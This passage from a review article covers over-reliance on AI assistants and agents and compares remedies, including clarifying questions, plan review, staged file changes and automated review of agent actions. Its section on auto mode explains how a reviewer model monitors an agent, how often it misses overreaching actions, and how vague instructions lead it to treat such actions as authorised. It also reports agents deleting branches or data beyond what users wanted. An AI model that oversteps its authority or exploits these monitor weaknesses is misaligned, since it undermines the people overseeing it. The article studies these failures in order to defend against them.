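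Explanations and sources also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of participants who saw only the answer would have asked one, compared with 26% of those who also saw an explanation and sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones. With only three such questions, something else about them may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

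### Telling people what the system gets wrong

A warning given in advance adds almost no work to each answer. Ventura and colleagues tested one with an AI system that classified images of skin lesions. They warned one group that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could sharply change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

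People who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but only on some measures. The warning had no detectable effect on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI. Whether the examples showed the system at its best or its worst made no difference.

On average, what people learned beforehand explained about 3% of the variation in how closely their ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. The set of cases they saw explained more than 30%. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether the warning would have changed how much they relied on the system. But the warning was vivid and specific, and a standing notice that an assistant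 "can make mistakes" seems unlikely to have more effect.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think about a problem before they can rely on advice. For example, the system may withhold its recommendation until the person has committed to an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply explaining the recommendation did. However, people performed better with designs they trusted and preferred less. The steps also mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

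That study predates conversational assistants based on large language models. More recent experiments with such assistants suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the advice is far from enough. The dermatology physicians and the students tested by Jones and colleagues answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers when the advice was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have reduced switching.

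An agent could ask its user to describe the expected result before it acts. For example, it could ask "About how many branches do you expect this to delete?" before showing its own count. A user who typed "five" would see at once that a command matching 140 branches was wrong, even without understanding the command. The attention argument from the theory of grounding also applies here, so the agent would probably have to ask such questions rarely for them to keep working.

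### How clarifying questions can feed over-trust

Assistants can ask clarifying questions to reduce miscommunication, but an experiment from November 2026 shows that these questions can have a side effect. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people make three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half received it directly.

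Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference that the instructions left open. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the instructions left open whether participants would install it themselves or have someone else do it. Each participant received three recommendations, of which one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation might be for a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch this by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

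| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted unchanged when it met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged when it broke one | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

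All of these differences except the one in naming faults were statistically significant. People who answered questions also felt better understood (5.4 compared with 4.9), and few found it an effort to answer.

The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations, whether faulty or not, without making them much better or worse at spotting faults. Sensitivity to faults (d′), calculated from the acceptance rates, was 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of decisions to 11%.

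The effect appeared mainly when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about. In those cases, people accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged and named the fault 23% of the time. When the fault was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43% unchanged, close to the 39% in the group without questions, and named the fault 37% of the time.

When an assistant asks a question and visibly uses the answer in its recommendation, the user has good evidence that it has understood something. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people then treat that whole part of the task as settled, although the exchange establishes only the preference. An assistant can know that someone wants to install a lock themselves and still overlook the deadline. If Claude Code had asked whether "old branches" meant the local copies, and the user had said yes, the question would have protected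 the server. But the user might then have been less likely to notice a local branch on the list that held unfinished work.

The parts that the assistant had asked about also matched the participant's own choice, and people may read advice less critically when it suits them. The experiment can't separate this effect from familiarity with the options. Familiarity could explain the faster reading, but it explains less well why people felt less need to double-check.

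General trust in the assistant did not differ detectably between the groups, so a standard trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. Even when people later said they had noticed a fault, they left the faulty part unchanged in 24% of cases. When they had only suspected a fault, they left it unchanged in 90%.

These results don't show that assistants should stop asking questions. The researchers planted equally many faults in both groups, so they measured the side effect of questions without their main benefit, preventing faults. If 20 recommendations in 100 are faulty and people accept 39% of those, they accept about eight. If questions raise the acceptance rate to 52%, people accept fewer faulty recommendations only if the questions also prevent more than a quarter of the faults, leaving fewer than 15 in 100. A question about which branches to delete could well prevent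 that many, but questions about minor preferences probably could not, which is another reason to ask few of those.

The decisions had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully if they did. The study also covered only broken requirements. The researchers left out factual errors because, in a pilot with 21 people, only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources, while six found a broken requirement. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not tested, extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that draw on clarifying questions, and a prompt afterwards that asks the user to compare the answer with their requirements.

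### Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

An agent can also show its plan before starting work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. In one group, the agent planned and acted alone. People in the other groups could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, or do both.

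People who did both got a correct result on 56% of tasks, compared with 54% for the agent alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who could only edit the plan did worse, at 47%, though this could also be due to chance. Three of the six plans were already good, and editing lowered their average quality from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For one of these plans, which was for setting and changing alarms, correct results fell from 95% with the agent alone to 75% when people edited the plan.

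Reviewing the plan and reviewing the agent's actions each helped only with mistakes that were visible at that stage. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent left one out because it could carry out only one action per step. The agent never succeeded on its own, while people who edited the plan got 10% to 13% of these tasks right. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary. When people could correct the agent's actions, success rose from 6% to 23%.

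Depending on the task and group, 73% to 97% of participants said they trusted a flawed plan to produce a correct outcome, and editing the plan did not make them more sceptical. He et al. conclude that plausible plans can mislead users. But their measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts trust as justified only if the plan received a perfect score. The agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time from a flawed plan, so trusting that plan was sensible. On the Japan trip, by contrast, 81% of people who left everything to the agent counted as well calibrated about a plan that the agent then carried out correctly 6% of the time.

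Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and correcting actions increased effort. People who did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30.

A plan works partly as a read-back, since the agent restates the request as the steps it intends to take. Clarissa also read measurements back to astronauts, but its published tests don't show how many errors this caught. The experiment by He and colleagues is only a partial test of read-backs. Each plan had more than ten steps and sub-steps, which take longer to check than a single sentence such as "I will delete 14 branches from the shared server". The participants were also following instructions written by the researchers, so they couldn't notice when the agent misunderstood what they themselves wanted, which is the kind of error a read-back is best at revealing. Claude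 Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, possibly because a plan lets them see that the agent has misunderstood what they want.

### Changes that can be undone

If people can't be relied on to catch a mistake before it happens, a system can keep the mistake from doing harm until someone has checked the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS keeps its changes in a holding area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

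Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage through in ten projects and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

In the remaining three cases, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied a project's source code to a test location and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the process. The changes were still in the holding area, so a user could have rejected them. The agent recognised damage that made no sense for the task, but not damage that a user might conceivably have wanted, which is the kind a misunderstood instruction is likely to produce.

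The safeguard did not slow down ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. However, a program played the user in these tests. A tired person might accept the final list of changes as readily as they approve commands, although reading one list is easier than reading dozens of prompts.

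YoloFS protects only files on the user's machine and, like Clarissa's undo command, can't reverse effects elsewhere. It would not have restored the database that PocketOS lost at its cloud provider or the shared branches on the server.

### Automated review of actions

Another approach is to have software review the agent's actions, as Anthropic describes for Claude Code's "auto mode". The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because version control can usually restore an edited file. A second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

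The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. When it blocks something, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If ten actions in 10,000 were overreaching, the full system would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 others, so only one block in six would be justified. That is tolerable because a wrongly blocked agent usually just tries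 again, while a false alarm sent to a person uses up their attention.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Automated review is therefore still vulnerable to vague instructions. By default, however, it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, which Anthropic says would block the deletion of the remote branches.

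These error rates are for an early version of the reviewer. Anthropic has since given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, automated review had a lower rate of unrequested harm than manual approval at every level of severity, though users had chosen their own mode. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports an independent test in which automated checkers missed between 29% and 87% of out-of-scope actions across ten experimental settings.

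Anthropic acknowledges that switching to automated review could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Its experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people do. People may also over-trust the reviewer and give agents riskier work because something is checking it.

### Training and reliance drills

General training has a poor record, both in Parasuraman and Manzey's review and in the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

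In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that staff practise on actual mistakes. In a reliance drill, an organisation tests whether its staff can recognise errors in AI-generated advice. Hunter and colleagues discuss the doubts an organisation might have, examine the benefits and risks for healthcare professionals, and conclude that drills should become standard practice.

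In a reliance drill, which plants errors to see whether people notice them, a planted error could reach a patient or a machine. Anthropic's tester experiment, in effect a large reliance drill, avoided this risk by changing only the text of the permission prompt. It shows that a drill can measure inattention, but not that people pay more attention afterwards.

Drills with planted errors might improve calibration. The students tested by Jones and colleagues became warier of a consistently wrong advisor only when they learned the right answers. Operational work often provides no such feedback, but a drill could if the organisation revealed the error straight away. However, too many planted errors could teach people to distrust an assistant that is usually right. In Rejc's laboratory experiment, trust did not recover during two error-free procedures.

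Drills would also be better at assessing a team than an individual. If each person faced five planted errors and had to catch at least four, someone who catches half of all errors would pass 19% of the time, and someone who catches 80% would fail 26% of the time. Pooling the results of 40 people would give a much more reliable estimate of how many errors get through.

### The remedies compared

The ratings of evidence below are judgements about how well each effect is established for people doing operational work.

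| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Effect on wrong output | Effect on right output | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Over-trust | People accept less of it | Unclear; agreement falls overall | Moderate: one large experiment, from 2024 |
| Explanations | Over-trust | People accept more of it | People accept more of it | Moderate, and unfavourable |
| Sources | Over-trust | People accept less of it | People accept more of it | Moderate: one large experiment with good sources |
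| Warning about limits | Over-trust | Not measured | Not measured | Weak: small, inconsistent effects on ratings |
| Thinking first | Over-trust | People accept less of it | Unclear | Moderate for older systems, weak for agents |
| Clarifying questions | Miscommunication | Should prevent some, but people accept more of what remains | People accept more of it | Moderate for the side effect on checking |
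| Plan review | Both | Corrects some flawed plans | Spoils some good plans | Weak: older model and assigned tasks |
| Staged changes | Both, for local files | Agent reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tests | No loss on routine tasks | Moderate for the software, weak for human review |
| Automated review | Over-reliance at permission prompts; some miscommunication | Blocks about 83% of overreaching actions | Blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions | Moderate: mostly the developer's own tests |
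| Reliance drills | Over-trust | May help people notice it | Could make people too suspicious | Weak: a proposal with indirect support |
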